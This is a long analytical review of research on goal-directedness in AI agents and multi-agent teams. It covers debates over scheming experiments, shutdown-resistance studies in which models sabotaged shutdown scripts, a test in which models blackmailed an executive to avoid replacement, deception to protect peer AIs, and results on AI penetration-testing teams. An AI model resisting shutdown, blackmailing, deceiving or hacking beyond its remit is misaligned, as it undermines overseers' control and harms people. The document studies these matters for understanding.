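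Psychologists disagree about whether people in assigned roles are passive. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and in the best-known version 65% went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", carrying out an authority's orders without feeling fully responsible. (His "agentic" means nearly the opposite of what the word means in AI.) In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that such people are "engaged followers", who believe in the authority's cause and serve it knowingly and creatively. Milgram's volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment, and to refuse when he said they had no choice. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being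 solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram. They reply that telling volunteers they had no choice broke an explicit promise that they could leave, and they cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought the study was a marketing test. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) found in two studies that people went further in an online version of the task when it was for neuroscience than when it was for social science, but a third study did not replicate this. The dispute is mainly about why people comply. Even an unwilling follower may be resourceful, but Milgram's experiments could hardly have shown this because volunteers only had to flick switches.

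### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) doubt that experiments on AI "scheming" have established much about goals. They use "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI system to have. The paper, written at AISI a year before AISI's own incident, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

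The apes seemed to do well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly cueing the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had simply learned that signing a lot brought food.

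Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. People rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing control conditions. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, as would a model that simply follows instructions. Summerfield's team suggests keeping an experiment's structure but changing its subject, to separate the behaviour from the menacing story around it. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better, and it wavers between the two. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, but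 the team considers it formally equivalent to many published findings, including some about models that waver between finishing a task and shutting down.

They object that terms such as "pretending" and "willing" assume what the experiments were supposed to show. An accomplished actor can play a gangster convincingly, even in unscripted scenes, but we learn little from the performance about what he wants or how he will behave after the show.

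Some researchers accept the actor comparison made by critics of their experiments, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the character has beliefs and desires, it makes sense to talk about them, and that the Assistant is the character people usually deal with. Unlike an actor, who goes home after the performance, an AI agent may stay in character for as long as it runs, with access to real tools.

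Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, share most of the worries about method. But they allow that optimisation may produce goal-directedness in both animals and machines, so calling it a human trait could prejudge the question. They also consider the objection that waiting for good evidence is too dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring and incident reporting, as long as nobody calls the evidence strong. Summerfield and colleagues similarly hold that the size of a danger should not affect how we judge the evidence for it.

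Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a system does, what effects it has, and why it acts. They want controlled interventions before anyone makes claims about intent. The reports on the 2026 attacks document actions and effects much better than causes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes monitoring real incidents because laboratory scenarios are too unlike ordinary use. This addresses the complaint about contrived scenarios, but an incident has no control group, so investigators would have to recreate the situation and change one thing at a time.

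Summerfield and colleagues grant that agents already form goals that no person gave them. For example, an agent working on a coding problem may decide by itself to download a software library and do so without asking.

### Four sources of a goal

Downloading the library is a means to an assigned end. An agent's goals can come from its assignment, from what the assignment requires, from its training, or from the agent itself. Suppose an agent steals a password and then passes a test. The theft could have any of these origins:

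- The goal is assigned if the task was to get the password. A company might set this task to find out whether its systems leak.
- The goal is instrumental if the task was to pass the test and the agent worked out that the password would help. If someone gives it a pass in advance, it should lose interest in the password.
- The goal is trained if the agent takes passwords because doing so led to high scores in training. It may then take this one even when the test is open to everybody.
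- The goal is self-originated if the agent wants the password for an end that appears in neither its task nor its role and isn't a means to either. It might keep the password after the test, for instance, and use it for a project nobody had asked for.

More than one of these can apply. An agent may steal the password as a means to a high score, while its eagerness for high scores comes from training. If the user had asked only for an honest attempt, that eagerness would also count as self-originated by the definition above, because the score would be neither part of the task nor a means to it. Some people would keep the term for goals that an agent reaches by its own reflection, but training also shaped how it reflects, so it is hard to say what would qualify.

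### Must the goal be the agent's own?

Some people hold that an agent has real goals only if it originated them. The underlying disagreement came up among readers of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), a post about why models resist shutdown. One reader argued that a model which adopts whatever goal its prompt contains is a powerful and dangerous tool, while a model whose own goal carries over between contexts is a dangerous agent in its own right. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that an order to switch off always comes first, can correct the tool but might not work on the agent.

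Another participant thought the risk was much the same in both cases, because each new copy of a model can work out that staying switched on or getting more access would help with its current task. All the copies can therefore behave in similar ways even if no goal carries over from one session to the next.

If goal-directed agents had to originate their own goals, almost no person would qualify. We get our goals from parents, schools and employers. Even when a person's goals come from her own earlier choices, other people helped form the tastes and values behind those choices.

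A defender of the requirement could answer that people can step back from the goals they receive. The employee who bribed an official can ask whether the contract is worth having, and she can resign. That does distinguish her from an agent that never questions its task. But it also changes the requirement from where a goal came from to whether the agent can revise it. Models have at least a limited ability to do this, since they refuse some tasks, though largely because developers trained them to.

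An agent can also have a goal of its own and still obey. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a walk on which his dog picked up something and wanted to eat it. Nobody had assigned the dog that goal, but he dropped the thing when asked. An agent with an assigned goal may be far less cooperative if its prompt tells it to succeed at all costs. For someone trying to stop an attack, it is more useful to know whether the agent will give up its goal on request than whether it thought of the goal itself.

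### Telling the explanations apart

Gupta and colleagues list four processes that can produce the same behaviour: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, acting on a habit that training has rewarded, such as "finish the task", and pursuing a genuine internal goal. An experimenter can tell some of these apart by changing one part of the situation. In the table, a role-follower does what its job or character calls for, while a goal-pursuer tries to bring about a particular result, such as access to a system or a high score.

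| Change | A role-follower | A goal-pursuer | When both do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or swap the role, but keep the task | Behaves as the new role requires | Works towards the same result, perhaps in a different tone | The new role, or the model's default character, calls for the same result |
| Block the usual route | Does what the role prescribes, such as reporting the problem | Looks for another route | The role is that of someone who never gives up |
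| Set the assignment against the score | Does the assigned work and accepts a low score | Goes for the score, if that is its goal | The assigned work is itself the goal, or the character is a cheat |
| State the limits clearly | Keeps to them, since they are now part of the role | Looks for a way round them if they block the result | The goal is to satisfy whoever set the limits, or the agent expects to get caught |
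| Take away the peers | Drops any part that it had only because of them | Carries on alone as best it can | The prompt supplied the role, or the work is too much for one agent |

Most of the overlaps between role-following and goal-directed agency arise because a role can include a goal. An experimenter can try to separate the two by changing the role from "relentless hacker" to "auditor who reports weaknesses and stops there", keeping the task and tools the same, and seeing whether the break-ins continue. The experimenter should also test rewordings that leave the role unchanged, to detect side effects like those in Ward and colleagues' trials.

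The best way to find a goal that came from training is to test the agent on an assignment that conflicts with the score, because the prompt then gives it no reason to pursue the score. The agent may still misread the assignment, so it helps to ask it beforehand what the user wants. If it answers correctly and then pursues the score, it is unlikely to be confused.

Removing an agent's peers changes several things at once, since they may supply a role, a goal or useful information. A better experiment would keep the information and delete only the requests. If the agent still attacks, the attack did not depend on its peers' requests.

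### The dispute over shutdown

Researchers have tried some of these changes in shutdown experiments. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Some models sabotaged the script and carried on.

The full study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

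Rajamanoharan and Nanda, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured how often the model went straight to the next problem, which let the shutdown happen, and counted anything else as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its answers first. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
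| The prompt warns of a possible shutdown message and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| The prompt also says that shutdown comes before everything else and explains how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had faced two conflicting orders and did not know which took priority. Gemini's chain of thought fits this. In 89% of the runs where it disobeyed despite the advance warning, its reasoning included some speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A participant in the discussion compared the model to a player in an escape room who hears a voice announce that taking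 the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the voice was part of the puzzle.

The clarified prompt both set the order of priority and explained how to comply, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified prompts left some resistance, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their version of the test. Thorstad adds that a single task in which no one came to harm is weak evidence about catastrophic situations, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

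Much of the public argument was about whether the models wanted to survive, but Palisade's researchers say they never claimed this. They too attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to finish tasks, which is still a goal, though an assigned one. In the last version in the table, the model had already achieved its goal when the shutdown came, and it no longer resisted. This version resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intention, and the result suggests that staying on had probably been a means to finishing the maths. The replacement version is some evidence against the rogue-AI story as an explanation, since it comes closest to the plot of such a story and the model complied every time. However, the model had clear instructions, and the story might have had more influence without them.

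Other experiments are harder to explain as task completion. In Anthropic's test in a fictional company, most models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the models under heavy pressure.

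Models may also protect other AI systems. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises research in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models used deception to keep peer systems from being shut down, without being told to. Repeating such an experiment with an ordinary program in place of the peer would help to show whether the models protected the peer because it was an AI or only because it was useful.

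## When coordination amounts to group agency

The tests described so far apply to one agent at a time. In several recent attacks many agents worked side by side, so a group may have been pursuing a goal even if its members were only following roles. Coordination alone doesn't show that the group had a goal, because very different arrangements can produce the same break-in.

### Five ways to coordinate

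| Form of coordination | What connects the agents | How a break-in might look |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Only the same model and prompt | Twenty agents each try to get in |
| Stigmergy | Traces left in a shared place | One agent leaves a working password in a folder, and a later one uses it |
| Central assignment | Instructions from one planner | An orchestrator has one subagent list the machines and another copy the files |
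| Shared intention | Each agent's intention that they succeed together | Two agents plan the attack together, and each changes its part when the other gets stuck |
| Group agent | Beliefs and goals of the group as a whole | A collective keeps to its aim while members come and go |

The table orders the forms from least to most demanding. Twenty parallel copies give no more evidence of agency than one copy would, even though they may look like an army to the defender.

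A zoologist coined the word "stigmergy" to describe how termites build large mounds without a plan, because they tend to add mud where earlier termites have put some. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) allows for this in its definition of a multi-agent system, whose members may interact by sending messages or by changing a shared environment. The accounts that AISI's agent left behind, which later agents used, are a small example. The agent need not have meant to help anyone, and a defender who monitored only messages between agents would have missed the connection. The message board in the Hugging Face case is harder to classify, because agents can use a board both to talk to each other and to leave things for whoever finds them.

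Automated security testing systems commonly assign tasks centrally. Schroeder de Witt describes systems in which a planning agent plans an attack and specialised agents carry out its parts. The planner need not be an AI agent. In the Taiwanese case, the attackers' software gave each agent its target or technique.

### Shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of what it takes for people to act together, using small cases such as a couple cooking dinner. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, sets out its conditions. Applied to a break-in, two agents share an intention to get into a network if and only if:

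- each intends that the two of them get in;
- each intends that they do so because of both agents' intentions, through detailed plans that fit together;
- all this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The break-in itself is a shared intentional activity only if these intentions also lead to it through mutual responsiveness, meaning that each agent adjusts its plans to the other's plans beforehand and its actions to the other's actions during the attack.

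The conditions exclude cases that only resemble cooperation. If a man takes hold of his wife's hands and chops vegetables with them, she isn't cooperating. If he secretly replaces the water in her measuring cup with wine, she does help to cook, but not in the way she planned. An agent that tricked another into unlocking a machine would fail the conditions for similar reasons. Singers who come in at fixed times by their watches, without listening to each other, lack what Bratman calls responsiveness in action. So do agents that start work on a schedule and never check on one another.

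A group with a leader can still share an intention. Shapiro imagines friends who appoint a captain for a sailing trip to Nova Scotia because they failed to coordinate in storms on an earlier trip. The captain can make their plans fit together by giving orders, and they are still sailing together. AI agents under an orchestrator could likewise share an intention, provided each intends the joint attack to succeed.

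An investigator would look for agents that take over when a partner fails, or that warn a partner its plan will set off an alarm. An investigator who found neither could not rule out other kinds of joint action. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig describes Bratman's later book as seeking sufficient conditions for small-scale joint activity, so a group might act together without meeting them.

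### Members who do not care about the aim

Shapiro thinks this happens all the time in large organisations. In his main example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says, and tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will be paid anyway. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or tried to change Charlie's mind. But if Charlie stays and finishes, they will have intentionally painted the house together.

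Shapiro therefore replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. On his account, a group acts together intentionally when:

- there is a shared plan for the group to carry out the activity;
- each member intentionally follows their part of it;
- the members settle conflicts about the activity peacefully and openly;
- these facts are common knowledge;
- the activity takes place because of the plan and because the members follow it.

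Members of a group share a plan if they accept it and someone designed it, at least partly, so that they could carry out the activity by following it. In a large group, only most members need to accept it. Accepting a plan means being committed to doing your part and letting the others do theirs, but it doesn't require caring whether the plan succeeds.

A group can pursue a goal even when its members only follow roles. Suppose a subagent scans machines only because its prompt calls it a scanner. If it fails, the orchestrator replaces it, and if one way in closes, the orchestrator sends the other subagents to try another. An investigator could show that the subagent was following a role by changing its prompt, and that the group as a whole was trying to gain access by blocking a way in. An investigator who tested only the subagents could wrongly conclude that the attack had no goal.

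Shapiro adds that planners have to give uncommitted members detailed guidance and often supervise them. A team of pure role-followers should therefore need long instructions and should stop or report back when something unexpected happens, and investigators can look for both signs.

A group can get work done without meeting Shapiro's conditions. He requires that members be able to find out about the parts of the plan that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with, though they need not know the whole plan. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the operators hid the real plan by claiming that the work was defensive testing. The subagents therefore probably didn't share a plan to spy, even though they did most of the work.

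Shared plans can also outlast the people in charge. Members can agree to obey whoever holds a position, such as captain, and to keep following the last captain's orders after a new one takes over. This would suit AI agents well, since any copy of a model can become the orchestrator by reading the previous orchestrator's notes.

### When the group itself is an agent

Acting together does not by itself make a group an agent. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They act jointly, but the agents are still the individual people. According to List, an agent of any kind must meet at least three conditions:

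- it has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals;
- it can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A firm or a robot can meet these conditions, just as a person can. List argues that some groups do, because economists and political scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents. If we need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real. A random crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, since treating it as an agent explains nothing. Dennett would say that a group is an agent if treating it as one works, whereas List regards this success only as good evidence that the group meets the three conditions.

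Many AI attack teams would have trouble meeting List's standard. If an orchestrator holds the plan and tells each subagent what to do, the orchestrator's goal explains nearly everything the team does, and a group goal adds nothing. A group goal would explain more if the attack kept the same aim after the orchestrator disappeared, or if the group settled on something that none of its members favoured.

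A voting rule can turn coordination into group agency. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks whether a group's members should vote directly on a conclusion or vote on the premises and let those results settle it. Suppose three agents agree to attack a server only if it is part of the permitted test, its weakness is real and the attack will do no damage. They could vote on whether to attack, or they could vote on each condition and attack only if all three are approved.

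| | Permitted? | Weakness real? | Harmless? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member thinks the group should not attack the server, so the group leaves it alone if the harness counts votes on whether to attack. But the group attacks if the harness instead counts votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from those results.

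List cites formal results of this kind, which he worked out with Pettit, to support the view that a group's agency does not reduce to that of its members. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the axioms behind the argument cannot naturally be read as either descriptions of how groups judge or norms for how they ought to. A sceptic could also say that the "group's judgement" in the server example is just the result of how a programmer set up the harness to handle nine answers. That seems right for a single vote. Showing that there is a group agent would require many such judgements that fit together over time and guide what the group does next.

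### Copies of one model

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly for people, who differ from one another and usually have to communicate to coordinate. Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating.

Shapiro points out that men who take off their hats in church follow the same rule without sharing a plan, unlike dancers in a chorus line who take theirs off together. Copies of a model with the same prompt are often like the churchgoers. If fifty of them choose the same server, they may seem to have agreed on it when the model just tends to pick that kind of server. Their matching choices are also weak evidence that the server was a good one, because they are close to one opinion repeated fifty times.

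Shared training can also let agents coordinate without communicating. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, contrasts interconnected planning, in which agents' plans take account of each other's plans, with parallel planning, in which each agent plans the whole group's actions. Two copies of a model might each work out that agent A should take the mail server and agent B the website, and then each do its own part. Their plans would fit together as well as Bratman's account requires, even though the copies had not communicated.

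An experimenter could separate these possibilities by telling only agent A that the mail server is closed. A will probably turn to the website. If B is planning in parallel, it will keep working on the website and get in A's way, but if it is responding to A, it will detect the change and move elsewhere. Replacing one copy with another company's model would also help, since coordination that depends on shared training should then get worse.

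### Personas in a guessing game

Similarity between copies can make coordination harder. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many were playing. If the target is 95 and the copies all reason identically, they will fail, because ten guesses of 9 total 90 and ten guesses of 10 total 100. To reach 95, some copies have to guess differently from the rest.

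Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained the rules and a suggestion to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

To tell a group from a mere collection of individuals, Riedl asked whether the whole predicts its own future better than its parts do:

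$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ (its total minus the target), $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess in that round minus an equal share of the target, and $n$ is the number of agents. $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ is a sign of synergy, which is information that the parts supply only in combination. For example, if two people each toss a coin and win when the coins differ, you learn nothing about whether they have won until you see both coins.

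The measure can miss coordination because, when several agents' guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times. This overlap is likely to be large among copies of one model. Riedl therefore added tests on pairs and trios of agents. He also compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data, in which he swapped guesses between agents or broke up their timing.

Groups showed signs of synergy under all three prompts, though some were weak. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, no more than chance would produce, but the pooled results were highly significant. The pair test was clearer, with about 32% of groups passing. Trios of agents predicted the group's later error only when agents were prompted to think about one another, and even then the best pair in a trio predicted the error about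 as well as all three.

Personas made the differences between agents more stable, so that some consistently guessed higher than others. Agents also drew on their personas when explaining a guess, and one compared the game to corralling cattle. But Riedl found no sign that the choice or variety of personas in a group mattered. The personas seem to have worked mainly as labels that let otherwise identical agents differ.

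Neither personas nor an added instruction to think about others significantly changed how often GPT-4.1 groups won. In Riedl's tests of other models, personas raised the success rate from 60% to 75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% for Qwen3. Adding the instruction lowered these rates to 71% and 58%. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the other players might be doing.

How far the coordination was "emergent" is also debatable, because the longest prompt asked agents to consider one another's roles and adapt to them. No group received that request without personas, so the experiment can't show whether the request would have worked without them. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, because it also arises in much simpler systems. Synergy shows that the members' behaviour fits together, which falls well short of List's conditions for an agent.

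### Jobs that nobody has

A role can also change what a group does through what it omits. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks either to one agent or to nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work and eight coders each did one part. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, and treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445.

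Teams tended to save money in ways that were worse for patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

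The explanation that Srinivasan and colleagues propose is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's. In the sepsis task, teams less often ran the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. (A Claude model extracted these facts from the transcripts. It knew how each run had ended, which might have biased it, but it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.)

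The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows the average increase in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team. It also shows how much of that increase remains after allowing for whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain in points | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 3.9 |
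| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix problems wherever they arose did not work as well. Giving the job to one agent seems to have mattered. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either.

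Srinivasan and colleagues assigned these arrangements at random, so the gains are good evidence that changing the roles changed the results. The figures for how much of the gain remains are weaker evidence about why, because the researchers observed who tested and fixed things but did not assign those behaviours. In the news task, the safety lead alone added 1.5 points on average, and the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage. Combining the lead with the document worked better and was the most reliable arrangement across both tasks.

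The transcripts suggest that in many runs nobody had checked what the program did to patients, though the finished programs alone might give the impression that the teams preferred money to lives. The coders kept to their assigned parts, as developers train them to do, and together they produced a result that a single copy of the same model would usually have avoided. Human organisations can fail in this way too. List cites the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

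The content of a role mattered much more in these teams than in Riedl's game. In the game, a persona helped to tell agents apart whatever its details, while in these teams the safety lead's instructions gave it a job that the other agents had been neglecting. Neither experiment involved an attack, but the sepsis result suggests how a group could attack a forbidden target without any member deciding to. An agent whose only job was to test passwords might assume that another agent had already asked whether the target was allowed, a question it might have stopped to ask if it were working alone.

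## Experiments with attack teams whose roles people wrote

Security researchers build teams of AI agents to test defences, usually on practice challenges or copies of software with known weaknesses. The researchers can run the same model alone and in a team, so their experiments are the best source on what dividing the work adds to an attack.

In most of these systems, people write a prompt for each role and decide which agents can pass work to which. Ordinary software starts the agents, carries their messages and stops them when they run out of time or money. The models decide what to try next and how. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists planning, memory and tools among the components that recur across 36 such systems. How much is left to the model rather than to code varies a lot. In CHECKMATE, one of the surveyed systems, a conventional planning program chooses the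 steps, and the language model only translates scan results into a form the program can use. In ARTEMIS, described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a supervising agent hands out tasks to subagents, and the system generates a new system prompt for each task, so the researchers do not write the roles in advance.

### A planner and six specialists

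*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that a single GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 known weaknesses when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. The agent was much better at exploiting weaknesses than at finding them. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by dividing the work among several agents.

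In their system, a planning agent explored a website and decided which parts to attack. It sent instructions to a manager agent, which called on six specialists. Five each focused on one type of weakness or one tool, and the sixth was a general web hacker. The researchers wrote the prompts and gave each specialist five or six documents to consult. The manager could read the results of earlier runs and send a specialist back with more detailed instructions.

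The test set was 14 real weaknesses in web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. Zhu and colleagues give most of their results as ratios, so the figures below are approximations calculated from those ratios.

| Version | Success per attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| One general hacker in place of the specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
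| Specialists without their documents | about 9% | about 34% |
| Specialists called at random, with no planner or manager | about 1% | about 7% |
| Single agent | about 4% | about 21% |

These percentages come from only 70 runs, five attempts at each of 14 weaknesses, so 18% is about 13 successes and 1% is one. The test also can't show how much the role descriptions mattered, because replacing the specialists removed their prompts, their documents and some of their software together. Removing only the documents lowered the success rate per attempt just as much.

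A single agent that knew which weakness to look for had up to 1.8 times the whole team's success rate over five attempts. The choice of model mattered even more. With two open models in place of GPT-4, the same team exploited nothing, partly because one of them, Llama 3.1, refused 31% of the time despite being assigned the role of a hacker.

### A layer between the model and the commands

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that have to pass through several machines to reach their target. They found that language models given a plain command line got lost in details. Between 47% and 90% of the commands from the best existing set-up had nothing to do with the task.

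Their system, Incalmo, lets a language model plan in terms of five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it. Conventional programs carry out each task, while other programs record the attack's findings and suggest possible routes. Incalmo's "task agents" are therefore mostly not AI agents, and the planner is the only language model in the standard version.

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo five times on each of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They counted a network as a success if the system obtained at least one important machine or set of data in at least one trial. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks, while the same model with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help succeeded on three.

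The researchers then removed parts of the system:

- When the planner had to choose among 19 smaller tasks in place of the five broad ones, it failed on all ten networks they tried, with each of ten models.
- When the planner could no longer consult the record and the suggested routes, it succeeded on one to five fewer of those ten networks, depending on the model.
- When language models replaced all the conventional programs, the system failed on all three networks they tried. It could still succeed when a language model replaced only the program for moving between machines.

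The third test limited each language model to ten exchanges per task, which may have been too few. Even so, the results strongly suggest Incalmo succeeded because of its tools. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, noted that the researchers had built some of those tools with the test scenarios in mind.

Newer models need this help less. According to Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only standard tools to steal all the personal data in two of five trials simulating the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Claude Sonnet 3.5, about a year older, failed in all five. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress on five of nine networks.

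### Five fixed roles

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAESAR, which has the most rigid division of labour of the three systems. A Detective gathers evidence, a Strategist proposes explanations and approaches, a General picks a plan that fits the budget, Executors carry it out, and a Validator checks the results. Code fixes the order in which they act and lets each agent write only to its own part of a shared workspace. Only the Validator can save anything for later rounds.

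The tasks were 25 capture-the-flag challenges from a 2021 competition. In this kind of challenge, the player has to break into a practice system or solve a related puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each system had five attempts at each challenge. Averaging the paper's results over the 25 challenges gives these success rates:

| Model | CAESAR team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 10% |
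| Grok-4 | 35% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 1% |

The comparison was unfair to the single agent in at least one way, and probably two. Software ran the team's commands, but a person had to type in the single agent's commands and paste back the results. The single agent's attempts therefore took much longer, often close to the one-hour limit.

The team could also save lessons from one attempt for the next, which the single agent apparently could not do. This seems to explain much of the gap between them. On its first attempt, the GPT-5 team solved about 40% of the web challenges, 20% of the memory-error challenges and almost none of the reverse-engineering challenges. The single agent averaged 28%, 8% and 0% on the same categories. By the fifth attempt, the team was solving about 80% of both the web and the reverse-engineering challenges.

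Qi and colleagues did not test the team with a role removed. They conclude that coordination contributed more than the model's ability, but their results cannot separate the effect of coordination from that of memory, and the success rate tripled from the weakest model to the strongest.

They also tried the same roles on a simulated executive guarding three secrets. Over ten rounds, the team extracted 14 secrets in total and a single agent extracted 7. The paper says the team was less likely to be detected, but in its table the executive caught the team in six rounds and the single agent in two.

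### Comparisons on more equal terms

In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) changed how the agents worked together but kept the tools, budgets and basic prompts the same. They ran each arrangement 120 times, using three models and 20 small practice targets with one weakness each. A run succeeded if the system identified the weakness and proved it was real.

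| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three copies working separately | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three copies that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Orchestrator, specialist and validator | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Orchestrator with a second, parallel branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The best arrangement had no division of labour and amounted to giving one agent three tries and keeping the best result. The orchestrator's team did worst, probably because a rule in the code let it test only the first suspected weakness on its list, while a single agent could work down the whole list. The result therefore counts against that design more than against specialised roles in general.

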